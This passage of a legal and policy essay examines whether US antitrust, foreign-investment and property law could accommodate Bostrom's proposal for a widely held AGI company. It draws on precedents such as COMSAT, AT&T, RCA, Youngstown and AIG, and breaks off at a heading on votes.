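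Officials have been suspicious of exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The head of the antitrust division invited worried AI companies to meet him instead. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that a 2014 government statement on sharing cyber threat information could be a model, but notes that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

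Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies that follow a government-approved voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. The government must first find that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness, and nobody has tested whether a pause in AI development would qualify.

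A law ordering every developer to pause would be simpler, because companies obeying the same order haven't made an agreement with each other. Under OGI-N, developers in the United States could then pause without losing ground to domestic rivals. Foreign developers could continue, so the better argument for OGI-1 is that combining American companies' chips and researchers might lengthen the American lead over them.

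### Making one company dominant

Bostrom suggests subsidies, among other measures, to give AGI Corp its lead, but an administration can spend only money that Congress has provided, and a tax break for one company would normally need a statute. The government has more freedom as a customer. It must usually hold an open competition for contracts, but there are exceptions for national security and for work that only one supplier can do.

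Restricting rivals' chips would be harder. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department block sales abroad, but not the sale of American chips to an American company for use in Texas. The Defense Production Act has let presidents direct scarce materials to defence work, and a president might try to use it to put AGI Corp first in the queue for chips. Rivals would probably challenge the order in court. Google would suffer less than other rivals because it designs its own AI chips. AGI Corp could lobby for all these measures with little antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that genuinely asking the government to restrict competitors does not violate the Sherman Act.

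Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Five companies with 20 per cent each score 2,000. If two of them merge, the score rises to 2,800 (40² + 3 × 20²), and if all five merge, it rises to 10,000, the maximum. Under their 2023 guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800.

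An exception for failing companies allows a competitor to buy one that is about to collapse, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy and has looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer. So a crash in the AI market could produce OGI-1 lawfully, without anyone planning it.

The waiver of antitrust enforcement that Bostrom has in mind would give limited protection, because an administration cannot stop states and private companies from suing. In 1988 California sued over a merger of two supermarket chains the day after the FTC gave its final approval, and the Supreme Court later held that a court can order a break-up in such a case. Private companies can also win a break-up. In 2021 an appeals court upheld an order that the door manufacturer JELD-WEN sell a factory it had acquired in a 2012 merger. A customer had sued, although the Justice Department had let the merger stand.

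These suits often fail. Several states lost their case against the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint in 2020, and a competitor has to show that it suffers from reduced competition, not just from facing a stronger rival. But the possibility of a suit would remain for years. In 1949 the government sued the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares that du Pont had bought by 1919, and the government won in the Supreme Court in 1957. Official encouragement is no defence. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that claimed federal officials had known about and approved their joint purchases of gasoline, because the companies had not obtained immunity in the way Congress prescribed.

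Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising a market, but a company may lawfully have a monopoly if it won its customers with a better product. It breaks the law if it gains or keeps its position by shutting competitors out. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had done this in internet search, partly by paying other companies to make it their default search engine. AGI Corp could therefore lawfully gain a monopoly by building better AI, but it would risk breaking the law if it then bought its rivals or used exclusive contracts to keep them from getting chips.

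An exclusive licence to develop AGI would need an act of Congress. Congress should also write any antitrust exemption into the act, because courts are reluctant to infer one.

| Step | What an administration can do now | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Spend existing funds, award some contracts without competition | New money, special tax breaks |
| Limits on rivals' chips | Control exports, perhaps set priorities for defence | A general power over domestic sales |
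| Mergers | Decline to sue | Protection from states, private plaintiffs and later administrations |
| Exclusive licence | Nothing comparable | The whole scheme |

OGI-N is largely compatible with existing American law, apart from doubts about joint pauses. OGI-1 is compatible if one company gets ahead on its own or buys failing rivals. If the government has to create that lead, it needs Congress for most of the important steps. Bostrom's single-company example therefore has much less of the speed and familiarity that he counts in OGI's favour.

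### COMSAT

Congress has created a company of this kind before. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a for-profit company that became the American member of Intelsat. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, communications companies such as AT&T elected six, and the other shareholders elected six.

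Congress wanted COMSAT to be widely held. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the act that sets out the company's structure, required the first share sale to encourage "the widest distribution to the American public". Communications companies could together own at most half the voting shares, and no other shareholder could own more than 10 per cent. Foreigners could hold up to a fifth of the shares not owned by communications companies, or about a tenth of COMSAT when those companies owned half. In June 1964 investors rushed to buy the shares at $20 each, and COMSAT received $196 million after costs, according to Reference for Business' *Comsat Corporation*.

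The three directors the president appointed to COMSAT's board had no veto, and the other twelve could outvote them. The government had much stronger powers outside the board. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated COMSAT's rates, approved its later share issues and borrowing, and could order it to add facilities. The president supervised its dealings with foreign governments. If the company acted against the purposes of the act, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. AGI Corp's regulator could have similar powers without any seats on the board.

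Congress did not exempt COMSAT from antitrust law, and it left room for other satellite systems. It also reserved the right to change or repeal the act at any time. A similar clause in AGI Corp's statute would make its investors uneasy, because Congress could take away the privileges it had given the company.

AT&T was a part-owner of COMSAT and a competitor in domestic satellite services. COMSAT News (1973) reported that the FCC would approve a lease between the two companies only if the directors AT&T nominated had never been affiliated with AT&T. Allowing AI companies' rivals and suppliers to own shares in AGI Corp could create the same conflict.

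COMSAT's special position lasted 38 years. In September 1998 Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, offered to buy up to 49 per cent of COMSAT as the first step towards a merger. On 17 March 2000 a new law meant to open the satellite market to competition ended many of the government's duties under the 1962 act, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Lockheed Martin (2002) says it acquired COMSAT in 2000 and decided in December 2001 to leave the business. Once Congress changed its policy, COMSAT had little protection against being bought and broken up.

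### AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was a widely held monopoly that lasted even longer. Berle and Means used it as one of their main examples of a company without a controlling owner, since its largest shareholder had less than 1 per cent of the shares. By the early 1980s it had about three million shareholders.

AT&T's regulated monopoly grew out of a bargain with the government. In 1913, facing antitrust action, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and restrict its purchases of competitors. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the federal regulator approved them, and the regulator approved nearly all of AT&T's proposals. OGI-1 would need a similar exemption for AGI Corp to buy its rivals without risking antitrust action.

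Regulators often took AT&T's side. The company forbade customers to attach other firms' devices to its telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The manufacturer complained to the FCC, which took about seven years to decide and then upheld the ban. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. AT&T had persuaded the FCC that the cup was dangerous, and an AI company might find it even easier to persuade a regulator that a rival's model is.

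National security concerns at first helped protect AT&T too. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. The Defense Department supported AT&T because it relied on the company for weapons work. In the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of unregulated businesses and license its patents. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary urged the administration to drop the case, but the head of the antitrust division refused. AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982, and seven regional companies took over its local telephone services in 1984.

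MCI, a competitor, had meanwhile won its own antitrust case against AT&T, though a later jury greatly reduced the damages. The courts rejected AT&T's argument that FCC regulation shielded it from antitrust law. The Supreme Court has since become more willing to leave regulated companies to their regulators, so AGI Corp might do better with the same argument.

When AT&T was broken up, its shareholders kept their AT&T shares and, for every ten they owned, received one share in each of the seven regional companies. A government could split up AGI Corp in the same way without seizing anything from its investors. But the AT&T break-up came almost ten years after the suit was filed, which may be longer than the whole period for which Bostrom intends OGI.

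## Foreign investors and rival states

No merger or antitrust exemption in the United States would stop a foreign government from building its own AGI. Bostrom proposes letting rival states buy part of the leading company. A state that expects to come second in a race for AGI has little to gain from the winner's success, so it hurries, skimps on safety and may consider sabotage. If its government and richest citizens owned shares in the leading company, they would profit when the company did well and lose money if someone sabotaged it. Their votes as shareholders would also give them some say in what it built. They would then have less reason to race, and the leading company could be more careful.

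Bostrom's suggested limit of 20 per cent applies to each country, not to foreigners as a group, so five countries could in principle own the whole company. Anthropic's offer price valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. At that price, a fifth would have cost about $300 billion, which is nearly three times what Anthropic and its founders raised in the IPO and about a tenth of China's foreign exchange reserves.

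Bostrom expects the investment now open to rivals to have only a marginal effect, but he can imagine shares making the difference if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. A rival might then slow down on its own and rely on the company it partly owned. Fear would be its main reason for stopping, and the shares would reduce what it gave up by doing so.

### How much difference shares could make

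In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. To estimate roughly how much owning shares in the winner could change this limit, suppose a fraction p of the rival's loss from coming second is financial and the rest is lost security and independence. A rival that owns a fraction f of the winner recovers that fraction of the financial loss, so its enmity falls from e to e(1 − pf).

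If the rival owns 20 per cent and half of its loss is financial, enmity falls by a tenth. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to about 78 per cent. Even if the rival cared only about money, the chance would still be 75 per cent.

These figures are illustrative, and they probably overstate how much owning shares would deter a government from sabotage. A government that had decided on sabotage could sell its shares first, or even bet on the price falling.

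### Shares in a crisis

Owning shares in foreign AI companies would give a rival state a reason to slow its own AI programme only if it expected the shares to pay out even when relations were at their worst. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Under American sanctions, the owner of frozen shares normally keeps legal title but cannot sell them, vote them or collect the dividends. China would have to expect similar treatment in a war over Taiwan, which is also when it would most regret having slowed its AI programme. The political scientist Dale Copeland has argued that trade restrains a state only while it expects the trade to continue, and the same is probably true of shares.

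Russia's example is also discouraging for Bostrom's hopes about elites. Many rich Russians had houses, companies and bank accounts in the West, and the government invaded Ukraine anyway. They may have had too little influence over the decision. Rich Chinese investors could be in a similar position. Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish, describes a Chinese technology founder's family office that tried to buy Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. Someone who invests this way may not want to tell officials in Beijing that he has a personal interest in an American company's success.

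Shareholder votes would give a rival state little influence over security decisions, because shareholders don't decide which models the army may use. If China owned a fifth of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would cast about 10 per cent of the general votes and have no say over the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. A government order can also override the board's decisions.

In February 2026, GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for citizens of countries that had invested in the company. Fortune (2026) asked whether Anthropic's valuation fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off its flagship product overnight. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar measures could recur, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's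 *Anthropic IPO丨招股書*.

The hardest problem for the argument is that foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government for access to AI. Bostrom expects that this government may restrict foreign sales of powerful AI. He accepts that China might therefore pursue its own project even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership since 2025, including their operations abroad. The US government has also moved to limit China's remote access to advanced AI chips, according to The Information's *Trump Admin Curbing Chinese Remote Chip Access* (2026). A Chinese shareholder would thus own part of a company that refused to sell to it, and its dividends would not give it access to the models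 that a rival's military was using.

Bostrom's own plan could make China feel less secure. In a footnote, he says the United States would keep its present options for hindering rivals, such as restricting their access to chips. The United States might also reward countries that joined in the restrictions with the right to buy AGI Corp's high-vote Class C shares. China would then see its neighbours gain votes in the company for helping to hold China back.

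He replies to such objections by comparing OGI with the likely alternatives. A secret American government project would offer rivals no profits or votes, so they would have stronger reasons to race. This is a fair point, and a small reduction in the danger is worth having if the drawbacks are small. But the American government would see a risk in letting a rival state become a large shareholder, because that state might learn the company's secrets or influence its choices.

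### What American law allows

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a part in important decisions. A purely passive investor with 10 per cent of the votes or less generally does not count as gaining control.

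No fixed percentage of shares amounts to control, which creates a difficulty for Bostrom. If AGI Corp were widely held, with one vote per share, and only half of the other shareholders' votes were cast, an owner of 20 per cent would have a third of the votes cast. A 20 per cent stake would look more like control the more widely the other shares were spread.

The president can block a deal on the committee's advice, even when the investor comes from a friendly country. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over the American chip designer Qualcomm. Broadcom had hoped shareholders would elect its candidates to Qualcomm's board, but Trump's order disqualified them all. The committee worried that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and leave the Chinese company Huawei to dominate 5G networks.

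In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump directed officials to keep investors linked to China out of American technology. He also welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, including shares without voting or other governance rights. Present policy might therefore let Chinese investors share in an AI company's profits, but Bostrom wants rivals to share in control as well.

Defence work further limits foreign owners. A company that handles classified information needs a security clearance, and the government examines it for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). If a foreign owner has too much power, the company can sometimes keep its clearance by reducing it. Under a proxy agreement, for example, the owner keeps the profits but hands most of its voting power to government-approved American citizens. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that government contracts bring in less than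 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so an AI company might give up classified work without losing much money. But Bostrom himself expects a host government to want full access to the most capable systems.

Export controls forbid a company to give foreigners controlled technology, but they do not generally forbid foreigners to own its stock. A Chinese director might therefore have to leave the room when the board discusses the matters of most interest to Beijing. Sanctions threaten ownership more directly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to declare an emergency and freeze foreigners' property, including shares they have held for years.

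In 2024 Congress went further and required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), ruling that it did not violate free speech. The Court accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. The case shows that a president's promise not to force foreigners to sell would give foreign investors little protection if Congress disagreed. It does not show that Congress could force small foreign shareholders out of AGI Corp, because ByteDance was TikTok's parent company, not a minority investor.

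The US law aimed at TikTok treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if investors from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together own at least 20 per cent of it. Bostrom suggests the same figure as the maximum for a single country. Congress wrote the law for apps on which people share content, so it may not cover a chatbot. Before the law can apply to a company other than ByteDance, the president must also find that the company poses a significant threat. ByteDance stayed just below the threshold, keeping 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business when new investors took it over in January 2026.

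| Rule | Effect on a 20% Chinese voting stake | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | The president could block it | Presidential policy on Chinese investment |
| FOCI limits | The company could lose classified work | The government relaxes its rules, or the company gives up the work |
| Export controls | Chinese owners and directors could not see controlled technology | The government grants licences |
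| Sanctions | The president could freeze the shares | Congress limits emergency powers |
| Law on foreign-controlled apps | The stake would reach the 20% threshold | A smaller stake, or an amendment by Congress |

Bostrom recognises that investors from countries with strained relations might need special waivers. A willing president could grant several of them without Congress, so a large Chinese stake is legally possible, but a later president could reverse much of this. CFIUS approval is somewhat more durable because the committee can normally reopen a case only if the investor misled it or broke its conditions.

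Promising never to use these powers would also weaken the government as a regulator. In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, the Institute for Law & AI counts export regulations and IEEPA among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI, and CFIUS review among the less promising. Until Congress passes an AI law, the government would be reassuring shareholders by giving up some of its few means of stopping a dangerous system.

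### Who owns AI companies now

Foreign governments already own parts of American AI companies, but the known large investors come from friendly countries. GIC, a Singaporean state investor, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, which is about 1 per cent of the company, or a twentieth of Bostrom's limit. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* also lists Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and MGX, which the United Arab Emirates backs. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. SoftBank, a private Japanese investor, owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025.

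AI companies also choose which foreign governments to accept as investors. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought nearly $500 million of the shares, which carried no voting rights.

Chinese institutions could not take part in Anthropic's listing, according to Gestión's unnamed sources. Several banks refused orders from mainland China and Hong Kong, or thought these investors were unlikely to receive shares. Some of the sources blamed the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control the export of defence products and technical data. This explanation is puzzling, since owning an ordinary share does not give an investor defence products or technical data. The prospectus contained no ban on sales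 to these investors, and the people involved did not expect formal written guidance. SpaceX's banks had also turned away Chinese buyers, who could still buy shares on the exchange afterwards.

Chinese investors can thus buy small amounts of these companies' stock on the market, but such holdings carry hardly any power. A large stake would be more conspicuous, because anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic's prospectus describes growing official concern about AI companies' contacts with the Chinese state. A company with that state among its largest shareholders would find it hard to avoid such contacts.

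### The founding of RCA

The United States faced a similar choice about radio in 1919. General Electric was negotiating to sell its Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter of the time, to the Marconi companies, which wanted exclusive use of it. Marconi's American subsidiary dominated commercial radio in the United States, and the British parent owned a large block of its shares. Britain already controlled much of the world's undersea telegraph network, and American naval officers did not want it to control radio as well.

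In April, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper urged General Electric not to sell. The company agreed, and in October it created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's business. General Electric bought out the British company's stake in American Marconi, whose president had told shareholders that government officials objected strongly to its British ownership.

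RCA's rules allowed only American citizens to be directors or officers, and limited all foreigners together to 20 per cent of the stock, whereas Bostrom would allow 20 per cent for each country. A government representative could attend board meetings and present the government's views, but not vote. President Wilson gave the position to Bullard.

The US government would not accept British influence over a strategic radio company, even though Britain had just fought a world war on America's side. It seems unlikely to be more relaxed about Chinese influence over AGI. The Communications Act of 1934 still generally bars foreigners from owning more than 20 per cent of a company that holds a broadcasting licence, although they can own more through a parent company.

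Other parts of the story are more favorable to OGI. The Navy wanted to keep radio under government control after the war, but Congress would not agree, so the country got a private company with government influence instead of a state monopoly. RCA and British Marconi then agreed to share patents and divide up territory. In 1921 they joined French and German companies in a consortium for radio in South America, with an American chairman who could veto its decisions. Companies from countries that had fought each other in the war were thus willing to share a strategic business abroad, even though the United States would not share control of radio at home.

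### If China were the host

Bostrom presents OGI as geographically neutral, so any technologically capable country could host an AGI company. He thinks China's weak property rights make a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. In his view, a Chinese company that gave foreign investors reliable assurances would still be better than one that did not, or than a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

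That comparison between outcomes is right, but the race-reduction argument depends heavily on how likely those outcomes are. If Americans could not safely own part of a Chinese AI company, they would have nothing to gain from its success, and only one side would have a financial reason for restraint. China would also have to build the trusted institutions that Bostrom counts as already available in the United States, and a short race may not leave enough time for that.

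Foreign investors have had mixed results in China. In 2021 the government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits and barred foreign capital from them. TAL Education, which traded in New York, lost about 70 per cent of its value in a day when the news broke. But the South African company Naspers, which bought almost half of Tencent for about $32 million in 2001, has made well over $100 billion from the investment with its subsidiary Prosus, as Tencent grew into one of China's most important technology companies. Like many foreign investors in Chinese internet companies, Naspers and Prosus own shares in a Cayman Islands company that has contracts with the Chinese businesses, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of those businesses.

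Foreigners can also invest in Chinese AI developers more easily than before. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the best known, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Some barriers remain, including US rules that took effect in January 2025. These rules forbid Americans from making certain private investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, but exempt publicly traded shares.

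## What property law protects

Foreign investors in an American AI company rely on American courts to protect their shares. Bostrom thinks they would be better protected than a country that had joined an international AGI project under a treaty. The Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes part of "the supreme Law of the Land", and when the two conflict, American courts apply the later one. So if Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, the other countries have no remedy in those courts. Some treaties also have no effect there until Congress passes a law to carry them out, which it may never do.

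The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, or to take private property for public use without just compensation. In law, a "taking" can also include a rule that destroys property's value. Congress cannot remove these protections by statute, only through a constitutional amendment, which normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

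### Bostrom's cases

Bostrom first gives examples of broken international promises. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and a memorandum signed at Hyde Park a year later, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to work together on atomic energy. They promised that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop, and Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. This episode is weak evidence about treaties because neither document was a treaty. Both were secret, the Senate never voted on them, and most members of Congress did not know about them when the act passed.

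The Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868 is a better example. It guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the United States took the land in 1876 and 1877 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that this was a taking of property and that the Sioux were owed about $100 million, most of it interest. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion, because they want the land. The Sioux won as owners of property, which supports Bostrom's view that property rights are stronger than treaty rights, but they waited 103 years for the ruling and did not get the land back.

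Bostrom then gives two cases in which property rights themselves failed. In 1933 Congress cancelled "gold clauses", which promised creditors payment in gold or its equivalent. John Perry, who owned a $10,000 government bond with such a clause, asked for $16,931.25 after the dollar lost much of its value in gold. Bostrom says the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in *Perry v. United States* (1935) because Congress controls the currency, but that was the reasoning in a companion case about private contracts. In *Perry*, eight of the nine justices thought Congress had no power to break the government's own promise, but five justices still gave Perry nothing because he had not shown that he was any poorer. The actual ruling is worse for Bostrom's argument than his account of it, because it shows that an investor can be right about the law and still recover nothing.

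The other case is the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when many lost homes, farms and businesses that they could not look after from the camps. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion orders in 1944, and Congress approved payments of $20,000 to each survivor in 1988. Bostrom regards such cases as exceptional, and he is probably right that American governments seldom take property without paying. But both cases happened during emergencies, and a government that wanted to seize an AGI company would very likely call the situation an emergency too.

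### Which foreigners the Constitution protects

Bostrom says the Fifth Amendment also covers foreign individuals and foreign states that own American shares. Supreme Court precedent supports him on individuals and companies from friendly countries. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the American government had requisitioned, even though the United States did not recognise the government in Moscow.

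The Court of Federal Claims hears large claims for compensation against the United States. Foreign citizens can sue there only if their own country allows Americans to sue its government in a similar way.

Foreign states are in a weaker position. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a foreign state is not a "person" protected by the due process clause. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The D.C. Circuit later treated a state property fund like the state itself because the government controlled it so closely, and a court could treat a sovereign wealth fund the same way. The clause on compensation doesn't use the word "person", so a foreign state might still be able to claim payment, but Bostrom writes as if this were certain.

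Property law protects owners least in war, because the government may confiscate an enemy's property without paying. In 1942 it seized nearly all the stock of General Aniline & Film, an American maker of chemicals and photographic film, believing that the German company IG Farben was the real owner. A Swiss holding company fought for the shares until the 1960s, when it settled for more than a third of the $329 million the government sold them for. A Chinese investor worried about a war over Taiwan would probably learn more from this case than from any that Bostrom cites.

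### Seizure by the president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided not to. The companies got their mills back within eight weeks of the seizure.

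*Youngstown* is the best precedent for AGI Corp's shareholders, because the owners in that case quickly recovered the property itself. It protects them against a president who acts without Congress. If Congress authorised a seizure, the shareholders could normally ask only for compensation, since courts rarely stop a lawful taking when the owner can sue for payment afterwards.

The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a priority order for the armed forces, but the government must pay fair compensation. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions for using this power when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The relevant section refers to plants and to articles or materials, and no court has decided whether it covers a company whose main asset is its model weights.

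### Rules that make property worth less

A government could also let shareholders keep their shares but forbid the company to sell its best product. The leading case on such restrictions is *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking. It considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it was. Owners usually lose under this test, especially if they can still use the property as they did before.

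A pause in AI development would be hard to challenge as a taking. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though owners could still argue their cases under *Penn Central*. Even a permanent ban might not require compensation. A rule that removes all the value of a piece of land is generally a taking, but in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Court remarked that owners of other kinds of property, at least goods meant for sale, should know that new rules might make it worthless. AI companies have warned for years that their products could be dangerous, so their investors could hardly claim to be surprised by safety rules.

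This partly helps OGI, because the host government can use its veto without paying for every delayed release. But a government with other motives could use the same powers to lower a company's value before buying it. Shareholders would then have to prove the government's motive.

Courts protect owners better when the government takes something for itself. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay farmers for the part of their raisin crop it required them to hand over, however useful the scheme was. Trade secrets can be property too, and an AI company's model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are probably among the most valuable. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that disclosing data a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because a statute guaranteed confidentiality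 during that period. Disclosing later data was not a taking, because Congress had changed the statute and the company knew the new rules when it submitted the data.

### What shareholders recovered in 2008

In September 2008 the insurance company AIG was about to collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it up to $85 billion, and the government took about 80 per cent of the company in return. Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder, sued for roughly $40 billion. In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares. He awarded no damages, however, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have lost everything.

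Two years later an appeals court threw out even the finding that the government had acted unlawfully. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's directors had already refused to sue. So although a government that takes existing shares must compensate their owners, the existing shareholders may have no claim of their own if it gets the company to issue new shares instead. Proposals for AI companies to issue stock to the government could raise the same problem.

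Shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, did little better. The government took control of both companies in 2008 under a statute passed that summer. The Treasury invested in them in exchange for a 10 per cent dividend and the right to buy almost 80 per cent of their common stock very cheaply. In 2012, as the companies were becoming profitable again, the Treasury and their regulator replaced the fixed dividend with one that took nearly all their profits. The Supreme Court noted in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the companies had paid at least $124 billion more than they would have under the old terms.

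The shareholders lost their main claim in *Collins* because the 2008 statute let the regulator put the public's interest ahead of the companies'. An appeals court rejected their takings claims in 2022. In a separate breach-of-contract case in 2023, a jury awarded some of the shareholders $612 million, about half of one per cent of the extra payments.

AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed rescuing, which made it hard for their shareholders to show that they had lost anything. The owners of a thriving AGI Corp could show an enormous loss. This would be harder if the government first drove the company into trouble, or if the AI market had crashed and the company needed public money.

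### Promises by the government

Bostrom would ideally put the host government's promise not to nationalise AGI Corp into laws and treaties. A later Congress could repeal the law or override the treaty with an ordinary vote, so a statutory pledge has the same weakness that he finds in international agreements. Courts also presume that a statute states a policy rather than creates a contract, unless Congress clearly intended a contract.

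A contract with the government gives more protection. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks, known as thrifts, to take over failing ones whose debts exceeded their assets. In return, regulators let the buyers count the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, when calculating whether they had enough capital. Congress restricted the practice in 1989, and many of the thrifts no longer met the capital requirements and failed. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts. Congress was free to change the law, but the government had accepted the financial risk of a change and had to pay damages.

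The government could make a similar contract with AGI Corp, promising to pay a stated amount if it nationalised the company. Repealing a law would not cancel that debt. But the official who signed the contract would need authority from Congress to commit so much money, and damages can take years to recover and be smaller than hoped. Glendale Federal, a thrift, sued in 1990, won $909 million at trial in 1999, and ended up with $381 million in 2004 after appeals. Bostrom designed OGI for a period that could be much shorter than those 14 years.

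### Paying for a company just before it succeeds

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. This measure works reasonably well for a railway or a field, but much less well for a company with a small chance of becoming extraordinarily valuable.

Suppose investors think AGI Corp has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth $0.5 trillion. Ignoring interest and any dislike of risk, they price it at $1.45 trillion (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5). The company's researchers then discover that their system works. If the government seizes the company before the news is public, it pays about $1.45 trillion, roughly a fifth of its annual spending, for something worth $10 trillion. An investor with a 1 per cent stake receives $14.5 billion instead of $100 billion.

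The shareholders could argue that a serious buyer would have inspected the company and discovered its success. A court might agree, but judges usually trust the market price of a heavily traded share, and a secret result is hard to value afterwards. The government would also be well placed to choose when to act, because any officials embedded in the company would be among the first to learn of a breakthrough.

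Investors who expected such a seizure would pay less for the shares. Let q be the chance that the government seizes a successful company just before the news comes out, and let P be the company's market value in trillions of dollars. If compensation equals the market price, then P = 0.1 × [(1 − q) × 10 + qP] + 0.45, which gives P = (1.45 − q) ÷ (1 − 0.1q).

| Chance that the government seizes a successful company | Value before anyone knows the result |
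|---|---|
| 0% | $1.45 trillion |
| 50% | $1.00 trillion |
| 100% | $0.50 trillion |

If seizure is certain, the company is worth no more than if it were sure to fail, even though the government always pays the full market price. Courts usually try to ignore a fall in value caused by the threat of a taking, so the final payment might be higher than in the table. They would have to estimate what the price would have been without the threat. AGI Corp would still have to raise money at the lower price before any seizure.

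A related rule could reduce compensation further. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the part of the price that its own wartime demand had created. If AGI Corp were valuable partly because the military urgently needed it, the government could make the same argument.

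### Votes

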